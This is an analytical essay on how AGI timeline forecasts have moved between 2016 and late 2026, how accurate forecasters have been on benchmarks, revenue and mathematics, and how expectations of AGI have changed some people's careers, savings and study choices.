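But expected dates have not moved steadily earlier since surveys began. Of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later expected dates by 2023. The big revision came during the year when ChatGPT was launched and many researchers signed open letters about AI's dangers. Researchers had seen a real advance, but there was also a great deal of excitement about it.

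### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Forecasters who publish their revisions provide weaker evidence of general opinion than surveys do, because they are few and self-selected. But they usually explain why they changed their dates, which survey respondents rarely do. The fullest record of revisions comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025.

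*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman during 2027. The group thought that year was the most likely, but their medians were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing the text would have been annoying.

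AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* later gave a history of two members' median dates for AGI. The group now defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table below applies the change of about 1.5 years that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) announced in April 2026.

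| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's biggest change came before the table starts. In 2018 his median was around 2070, but by November 2020 he gave a 50% chance of reaching a "point of no return" by 2030. From the end of 2022 to January 2025 his date stayed at 2027, so his remaining time fell from about four and a half years to two and a half. During 2025 he moved the date later, and his remaining time doubled to about five years. The fact that AGI didn't arrive that year explains very little of this shift. If he had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2025, ruling out that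 year would have pushed a median two and a half years away only about four months later.

Lifland's dates were 31 years later than Kokotajlo's in 2021 but only 3 years later by April 2025, mostly because Lifland moved his earlier. He attributes several of his changes to better-than-expected AI test scores and the group's own models. He says he forgets exactly why he moved to 2035 in mid-2024, but that it was at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Few forecasters admit to being influenced this way, though it is probably common.

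#### Later dates in a year of faster progress

In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his expected date from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and the researcher Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between doing well on tests and being useful at real work. That August he moved it to the end of 2029 and endorsed much of a reassessment by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked at a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times how long human experts take to do software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time.

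The length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer record. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo became more cautious despite this acceleration. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments for much faster progress, with AI reaching eight-hour tasks by that summer, but this did not happen. Forecasts change when progress differs from what people expected, so expected dates can move later even when progress speeds up.

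In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's own scenario. At that rate, a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months.

#### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

By April, faster progress in coding had reversed the direction, and the forecasts moved earlier. The main milestone in that update was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite new METR data, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, that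 he reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to about one.

The second reason is weaker than the first. METR measured the doubling time, but nobody has measured how long a task an AI must handle before a company could do without its engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged this weakness in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and switched to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI's help.

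Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting uplift. An earlier METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the Automated Coder by about a year.

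Combining this method with two others gave Kokotajlo a median of November 2027 and Lifland a median of January 2030. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which encouraged him, but he had chosen the inputs for all of them and says he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time. Lifland saw a one-in-ten chance that coding would not be fully automated until after 2070.

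#### The November reversal

In an early November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra added that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

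Five days after the METR report, the AI Futures Project changed its dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

They mainly forecast a third milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had expected this sooner than his colleagues did, but gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Most of their simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher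 between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the new dates didn't depend on a single curve, though they depended heavily on METR's estimate. The group also warned that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first endorsed METR's findings on how fast AI is automating AI research, but came to think that people were changing their views too quickly. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI research to AI that beats experts in every field, because data from outside AI research may be slow to collect. The METR report contains no evidence about that step. Tadepalli also thinks that Anthropic's use of more computing power for experiments could explain part of the acceleration.

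The first objection seems right, though it affects how far people should move their dates more than whether they should move them. Suppose someone expects TED-AI to follow the Superhuman AI Researcher by five years. If they bring their date for the researcher forward from the end of 2028 to the end of 2027, they should bring TED-AI forward from 2033 to 2032. Only people who already expected a very short gap have reason to put TED-AI in 2027. After reading the same report, one careful reader can therefore move their forecast by a year while another ends up close to certain that everything will change within two years.

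### Metaculus and Sentinel

The forecasting site Metaculus has the longest continuous record from a large group. In 2020, its users' median for AGI was about 50 years away, or around 2070. By spring 2023 it was 2031. It then changed little. It was still 2031 in December 2024, and by February 2026 it was two years later, at 2033, which left about seven years.

Anyone can join Metaculus, and the excitement over ChatGPT probably attracted people who already expected AGI soon. These newcomers could have moved the median even if nobody changed their mind. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Kokotajlo, who has posted forecasts on the site, made a similar move between 2018 and 2020. The site also has more than one AGI question. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), Metaculus users expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028, five years before their date for the harder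 version, which requires robotic skills. Someone who compared the harder question's date in 2024 with the easier one's in 2026 would see a large shift towards short timelines, even though the harder question's date was moving later.

Sentinel, a small team that publishes regular forecasts of global risks, asks about a more distant milestone: an AI "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". In the first half of 2026, its combined estimate was 2031, assuming no slowdown and no catastrophe. This was the median of five forecasters' medians, which were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. Sentinel at first misprinted the estimate as 2039, so anyone who recorded that date would later greatly overestimate how far the group's forecast had moved.

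Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that Sentinel's median had moved to about 2028 by November. If the same five people answered, at least three of them must have had individual medians of about 2028 or earlier. The three who had expected superintelligence soonest could have produced the whole change by each moving two or three years earlier, while the other two stayed at 2038 and 2050. The group's median could therefore have moved three years without the five disagreeing any less than before.

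According to Croxton's headline, superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". One Sentinel forecaster had already put a 10% chance on it arriving by October 2027 in the earlier round, when the combined date was still 2031. The early end of a forecast range can stay the same while the median moves by years.

### From the first Cerebral Valley summit to late 2026

No one has asked the same Silicon Valley founders and investors the same question about AGI twice, so the evidence of change is mostly about what they discuss. Heath attended the Cerebral Valley AI Summit three years in a row. At the first, in 2023, AGI came up throughout the event, and one founder said onstage that "we're going to be dead" by the time OpenAI released GPT-10. In November 2025, several speakers remarked on how little anyone was talking about AGI, and they mostly discussed winning customers. Renbarger and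 colleagues, writing for the organisers, also wrote that AGI was fading from the conversation while the industry entered a "practical phase".

The guests had not necessarily moved their dates back by years. In 2023 many of them were still deciding what to build and had little to lose by speculating. By 2025 they had products, staff and competitors, and even a founder who expects AGI in 2030 still has to sell software next quarter.

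A year later, the mood in some Bay Area circles was very different. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people re-evaluating their timelines after the METR report. Dwarkesh Patel, who had doubted in mid-2025 that AGI was close, now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Short timelines were already a common topic at The Curve in October, before METR published its report.

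Mowshowitz also devotes a section to the many sceptics, and his examples are mostly people who think about AI's future for a living. The founders at Cerebral Valley are a different group, so comparing them in 2025 with safety researchers in 2026 would exaggerate the change. The November revisions are also far from independent, because many stem from the same METR report. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her essay.

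### When the numbers move but the beliefs don't

A change in what a forecast assumes can look like a change of mind. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its dates would now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It hadn't been clear about this before. Its published documentation implied that members had allowed for possible slowdowns, but some had already been ignoring them.

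Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 if nobody slows it down, and a 20% chance that governments or companies will delay it past then. Their overall chance for 2030 is 40%. If they switch to publishing only the figure that assumes no slowdown, their published estimate rises from 40% to 50% even though their beliefs haven't changed. A family deciding how much to save needs the overall figure, because it accounts for a possible slowdown. The gap between the two figures grows as a slowdown becomes more likely, and the AI Futures Project is itself campaigning for one.

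The group's April and August updates mainly concerned the Automated Coder, while the November one concerned the Superhuman AI Researcher, so comparing November's headline date with the other two mixes different milestones. August's update also included Brendan Halstead's forecasts for the first time, so an average of its forecasts would not have been comparable with April's. Treating the larger gap between the AI researchers' 2047 and the Summit on Existential Security's 2033 as a change of mind would be a similar error.

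Journalists have also confused different summaries of one person's forecast. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new medians or model results. Since *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved by one year, from 2027 to 2028, and his median by about two and a half, from 2028 to December 2030. Comparing the old most likely year with the new median makes the shift look like nearly four years. Some of the newspapers also attributed to Kokotajlo a prediction that the group's website had generated from Lifland's settings.

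Outdated reporting can make timelines seem to be getting longer when they are getting shorter. On October 12, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) presented Kokotajlo's January revision as a current development and described it as a move from 2027 to 2034. Further down, the article also gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence, a later milestone than AGI. Kokotajlo's median for AGI in January was December 2030, and he had moved his forecasts earlier in both April and August.

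## How accurate the forecasts have been

Most AGI forecasts can't be scored yet because their target years are still in the future. Even then, people will disagree about the result because they define AGI differently. A forecast of AGI by 2026 has probably come true under Aidan Gomez's definition, but as of early 2026 it had not under Dario Amodei's stricter one.

Forecasting tournaments get around this by naming a judge. One question in a 2022 tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts 9%. The question will get a clear answer, but it will partly depend on Bostrom's standards.

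If AGI doesn't arrive by an early deadline, that is also only weak evidence about whose forecast is better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and another gives it 1%. The first therefore puts the chance that it won't arrive by then at 90%, and the second at 99%. If it doesn't, someone who trusted them equally should favour the second by only 52% to 48%, even though the two forecasters' median dates may be decades apart.

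Forecasts of nearer milestones, such as test scores and company revenue, are a better test of accuracy because they can be checked against agreed numbers within months. But a person who forecasts these milestones well may still be wrong about AGI.

### Most groups expected slower progress

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AGI who sits on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had mostly overestimated it, but only slightly.

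Todd forecast faster progress than most panelists did, but still underestimated it. One example is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard maths problems whose answers a computer can check. The best AI solved 2% of them when the test launched in late 2024, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls a feeling that the problems would be beyond AI for years. In August 2025, Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

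METR's task-length measure also rose faster than expected. The version used here is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when LEAP surveyed its panel in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd had forecast 6 hours by the end of the year and thinks that is on track.

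Revenue forecasts use annualised revenue, a company's recent sales scaled up to a full year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by year's end may be too high.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often averaged the new trend with the older, slower one. He also thought about test scores in percentage points. On the curve he now uses, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expected another two-point rise from 10% would have predicted only 12%.

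The 2022 tournament showed the same pattern. Its forecasts included four milestones that AI has since reached: high scores on three tests and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Neither group underestimated technological progress in general, since both expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did.

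These misses are not independent, because a single surprise, the faster trend since 2024, could have made forecasts of maths, coding and revenue all too low. The record clearly shows that most people underestimated this period, but it is weaker evidence that they will underestimate the next one.

### A Millennium Prize problem, 28 years early

The largest known miss was about mathematics. In the December 2024 ESPAI, the median AI researcher expected that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

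A researcher can give a median of 2054 and still allow for an early solution, but probably not one this early. Even a very uncertain researcher, with an 80% interval of about 4 to 200 years, would have given a solution within 21 months about a 3% chance, assuming a lognormal distribution with a median of 30 years.

LEAP's panel came closer, though its question was easier because AI only had to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a quarter of them put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

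Todd put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. In mathematics that gap turned out to be small. This is the best evidence so far that high test scores can quickly lead to real achievements, although mathematics suits AI unusually well because proofs can be checked.

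Some people expected progress too soon. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and marks the prediction false. McLau's date was off by about nine months and the median researcher's by 28 years, but a list of hits and misses would show only McLau's error.

### What people with short timelines expected of 2025

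The best test of forecasts by people with short timelines is an AI Digest survey of 421 respondents, recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter. Around the start of 2025, they predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so their timelines were much closer to the Valley's than to those of the researchers in ESPAI. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

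| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
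| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The group was very accurate on two of the five tests, but predicted too little progress on two others and too much on SWE-bench Verified. They also expected far more public concern than there was. Some who gave the highest figures thought job losses and safety worries would alarm people in 2025. Their biggest miss was revenue, which was almost twice the median forecast. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19 billion, which is still too low.

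Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the intervals contained the true answer, but for revenue only 58% did. The average over the seven measures was about 77%, so the respondents as a group were only slightly overconfident.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly lower on the tests than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

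### What public scorecards count

Public scorecards make company leaders look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 well-known predictions, of which five had been settled by September 2026. Only one came true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The four misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them
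- Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code
- Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

By its own description, the ledger chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bold. The State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions, has a much better record, with 48% full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial ones, compared with the ledger's 20%. The gap reflects how the two lists were chosen as much as how well anyone forecasts. At the extreme, Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* collects 44 statements that all failed, so its success rate would be close to zero however good the forecasters were.

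A list of sceptics' failed predictions gives the opposite impression. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checks the predictions of a prominent critic who called Meta a dying company in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026.

Whether a forecast failed also depends on its wording. Hinton predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists do. The ledger marks him wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, but employment figures can't settle that prediction. They do show that his advice to stop training radiologists was bad. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, quotes Altman as saying that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. Because Altman said "may", his claim can't strictly be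 wrong, though most listeners would have expected more than they got.

The best-documented forecast is Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That October he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true of many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half the code that Anthropic's staff were adding to its products and tools, and would reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after the prediction. By that estimate, the milestone would take two or three times as long as Amodei predicted, even if he meant only code at Anthropic.

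That error fits Todd's rule of thumb that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will probably take 6 to 18 months. Applying the same factor to Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses" in "one to three years" gives one to nine years. But Todd's rule comes from short forecasts of narrower achievements, and nobody has tested it on AGI.

### How closely events have followed AI 2027

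The AI Futures Project grades its *AI 2027* scenario by speed, so that a near miss doesn't count as a total failure. It estimates a multiplier for each prediction, where 1 means events are keeping pace with the scenario and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, six months after publication, or about a third of the scenario's pace.

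The combined figure depends on how the group averages the predictions. In the February grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category and got the headline figure of about 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, which they thought deserved less weight. A very low score for uplift, the speedup that AI gives to research, also contributed to the shortfall. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this score was low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level.

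By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company bringing in $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue for that month at about $65 billion.

If the whole scenario ran at 70–90% of its planned speed, the superintelligence it describes for the end of 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. But the grading behind this calculation covers only the early part of the scenario. The events of 2025 and early 2026 could not test the scenario's most disputed claim, that AI will take over AI research in 2027 and then improve extremely fast. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Matthew Barnett, who expected *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until around 2029 but did not expect American economic growth to pass 15% in any year up to then. Events so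 far fit Barnett's view as well as they fit the scenario.

### From "right about benchmarks" to "right about AGI"

Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, argues that people who worry about powerful AI have earned some trust by forecasting the near future well. One of his examples is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and the total is on course for $650 billion to $700 billion. But *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which graded eight of his claims mid-year, still listed AGI by 2027 as open. It marked three claims as on track, on investment, computing power and how well models do knowledge work.

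There is little evidence that good short-run forecasters are also right about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. That result is about risk rather than AGI dates, but in the AI Digest survey, people with early and late HLMI dates also did about equally well.

People with different AGI timelines may agree about test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI dates differ largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to progress towards AGI than Lifland does. If two such forecasters both correctly predicted a FrontierMath score of 90%, the result would not favour either one's AGI date. Epoch AI also points out that RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions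 of lines of code and many jobs running at once.

The recent record should still change the minds of people who expected AGI late because they thought AI would need decades to do original mathematics. It is much weaker evidence against the view that AGI will come late because AI learns poorly on the job, since none of these tests measures that ability.

### Little effect yet on GDP and jobs

Todd reports that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Most forecasters expected this, though sceptics sometimes treat it as a failure of the short-timeline view. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue as normal for a while. The people who got this wrong made much bolder claims. For example, one online commentator predicted in 2025 that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

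AI revenue can grow very fast without noticeably changing national statistics. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July is at most 0.1% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion. AI use at work is also growing from a low base. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. If AI cut the time those tasks took by 30%, it would save less than 2% of all working time.

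The small economic effects are therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, but better evidence about how long a new ability takes to change ordinary jobs, which may matter more to someone planning a career. A more direct test should come in 2030, when the 2022 tournament's questions about the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work are due to be settled.

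## Reported changes to careers, savings and family plans

Some people say that expecting AGI soon has changed where they work, how much they save or whether they want children. Most of these accounts come from forums where AI risk is a regular topic, so they are detailed but unrepresentative. Journalists have reported a few more cases, some second-hand. Surveys reach far more people, but their questions are nearly always about AI in general, not about when AGI will arrive.

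The accounts are good evidence that some people act on short timelines, but they are not good evidence of how many do. People who cite AGI as their reason often had other reasons too.

### Changing jobs and leaving university

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later dropped out. She told Forbes, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI" (quoted in Landymore, *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*). She took a job as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

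Blair left MIT only partly because she expected AGI soon. She also expected human extinction in a large majority of scenarios. A student who shared her timeline but expected AGI to go well would not have had that reason to leave. Blair had also gone to MIT hoping to meet people who cared about AI safety, and apparently didn't find enough of them.

In the same article, Nikola Jurković, who had been active in Harvard's AI safety club, argued that if AI is going to automate a student's career by the end of the decade, each year of college takes a year away from that short career. He thought AGI was maybe four years away and full automation of the economy maybe five or six.

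This argument is strong only if the date of automation is close to certain. If automation is six years away, a student who skips a four-year degree can work for six years instead of two, so a graduate would have to earn three times as much a year to catch up, ignoring fees. If it is 20 years away, the student can work for 20 years instead of 16, and a graduate needs to earn only 25% more. Someone who thinks both dates are reasonably likely has much less reason to leave than Jurković's estimate alone suggests.

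In *How do I plan my life*, a forum discussion about rapid AI progress, one contributor strongly discouraged almost anyone who wants a high-impact career from dropping out, unless they have an excellent alternative. The contributor suspected that a degree may become more useful to job applicants as AI improves, because employers will find it harder to tell applicants apart with a test if everyone can produce decent work with AI's help. That seems plausible as long as employers still hire graduates.

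In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a forum thread apparently from around 2022, people described changes they had made for personal reasons. A particle physicist was moving into AI alignment, partly out of altruism and partly to keep themselves and their friends alive. A newly qualified doctor in India had ruled out specialist training longer than ten years, and hoped to become a citizen of a richer country within about seven, before automation destroyed the value of cheap labour at home. The doctor also wanted to avoid radiology and surgery, because AI and robots might take them over, and thought psychiatry was safer.

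The choice about radiology shows how a good forecast of AI's abilities can still lead to a doubtful career decision. The number of American radiologists has grown despite Geoffrey Hinton's warning, and they earn around $500,000 a year, according to 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd in a May 2026 interview with the organisation. He said demand has continued because radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images. The doctor may yet prove right, but anyone who avoided the field because of AI has so far missed out on a well-paid career.

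Todd has changed his own work too. When AI was advancing fast in 2015 and 2016, he kept building the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. As timelines shortened, he came to think the case for working directly on AI was getting stronger, and he has done so for the last few years. His organisation, 80,000 Hours, also decided to concentrate on AGI, partly because it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It had to redirect its programmes, which takes more effort than telling a forum that one's plans have changed.

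Moves into AI companies are harder to interpret, because they would make sense even for someone who doesn't expect AGI soon. Landymore mentions that many students are dropping out to join AI startups, but those startups also offer high pay, interesting work and shares that could become very valuable. Long working hours are hard to interpret for the same reason. A founder who works 80 hours a week may be trying to succeed before AGI arrives, beat a rival or avoid running out of money.

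### Acting sooner or building skills slowly

People who expect AGI within a few years often advise others to act quickly. *Policy career planning*, a forum post about working in AI policy, argues that if the next one to four years are especially critical, readers should be wary of plans that start with a long qualification, such as a six-year PhD. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* recommends that people with some work experience typically spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then start applying for jobs.

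In the interview, Todd bases his advice on three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years, and AGI follows around 2028 to 2030. In a slower one, bottlenecks such as scarce computing power delay this automation until the early 2030s. In the slowest, today's methods stop producing gains and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

One argument for acting as though the fastest scenario were certain is that the world would be least prepared for it and few people would be working on the problem, so each person's work would matter more. Todd counters that many people can't do much that soon. A student who has just started college might not graduate before 2029, and someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate.

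The timelines from earlier sections allow a rough comparison between working now and gaining experience first. Suppose ten years of experience makes a person ten times as useful, and that their work only counts if it comes before AGI. The lognormal curve for "2 to 20 years" gives a 30% chance that AGI takes more than ten years, so a year of work in 2036 is worth 10 × 0.3, or three times a year of work now. On Dario Amodei's early 2026 forecast, the chance is 10% and the two are equal. If work now is also worth three times as much because so few people are doing it, the two are equal on the first forecast, and work now is worth three times as much on the second.

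Todd concludes that people should generally plan for a date a little later than the fastest scenario. He thinks students should usually focus on the middle scenario, because they have the most to gain from experience, while established professionals can concentrate on the fastest. He rejects the idea that it is "three years or nothing" for most people. He admits that quick moves often fail, since many AI safety jobs attract far more applicants than there are places. He suggests that people who get no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere.

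Toby Ord's Forethought essay makes the fullest case for work that takes years to have an effect. Founding a research field, completing a PhD, writing a book and changing career can take five years or more to produce results, but the benefits can be very large. After his book *The Precipice* came out, Ord thought that AI was too close for him to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

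The discount is much larger for people with shorter timelines. The same book keeps 60% of its value on the "2 to 20 years" curve and about 29% on Amodei's forecast. Even at 29%, it would be the best choice for someone whose next-best option was worth a quarter of the book's value before the discount. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI. He wrote that before the forecasts of November 2026, and anyone who accepts those forecasts should expect fewer slow projects to remain the best option.

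Ord also considers what a whole community should do. A community can hedge more easily than one person, because some members can work on next year's legislation while others train for the 2030s. One person who splits their time might finish only half a PhD, which is not much of a hedge. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk are betting on an early date rather than hedging.

### The fall in computer science enrolment

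Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, Business Standard reported that October in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*. Over two years, undergraduate enrolment fell by 18% and graduate enrolment by 27%. The undergraduate figures imply a fall of about 7% in the first year, so the decline was speeding up.

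These numbers may not show that young people expect AGI soon, because press coverage gives other explanations. Business Standard's headline points to the loss of jobs to AI, and these are mostly entry-level coding jobs. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) names affordability, new limits on federal loans for graduate students and uncertainty about AI in technology fields as influences on enrolment overall. The loan limits could explain part of the fall among graduate students, but not the fall among undergraduates.

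A general expectation of AGI should also have affected enrolment in other subjects. AGI could do the work of accountants, lawyers and marketers as well as programmers, so a student who expects it in 2030 has little reason to switch from computer science to accounting, and some reason to skip college altogether. But total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, according to the source of the data, the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (Palmer and Knott, 2026) reports that undergraduate growth has slowed. Students seem to be choosing different courses, as they would in response to bad news about programming jobs in particular.

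Belief in short timelines could also increase computer science enrolment, since a student who expects AGI in five years might choose the subject to help build it or make it safe. The totals would then reflect both students who joined because of AGI and students who left because of it. A university could try to separate these effects by asking applicants who turned down computer science for their reasons, and then asking when they expect AGI. The Clearinghouse's enrolment records contain neither answer. Its figures are also preliminary, and it will publish final ones in January.

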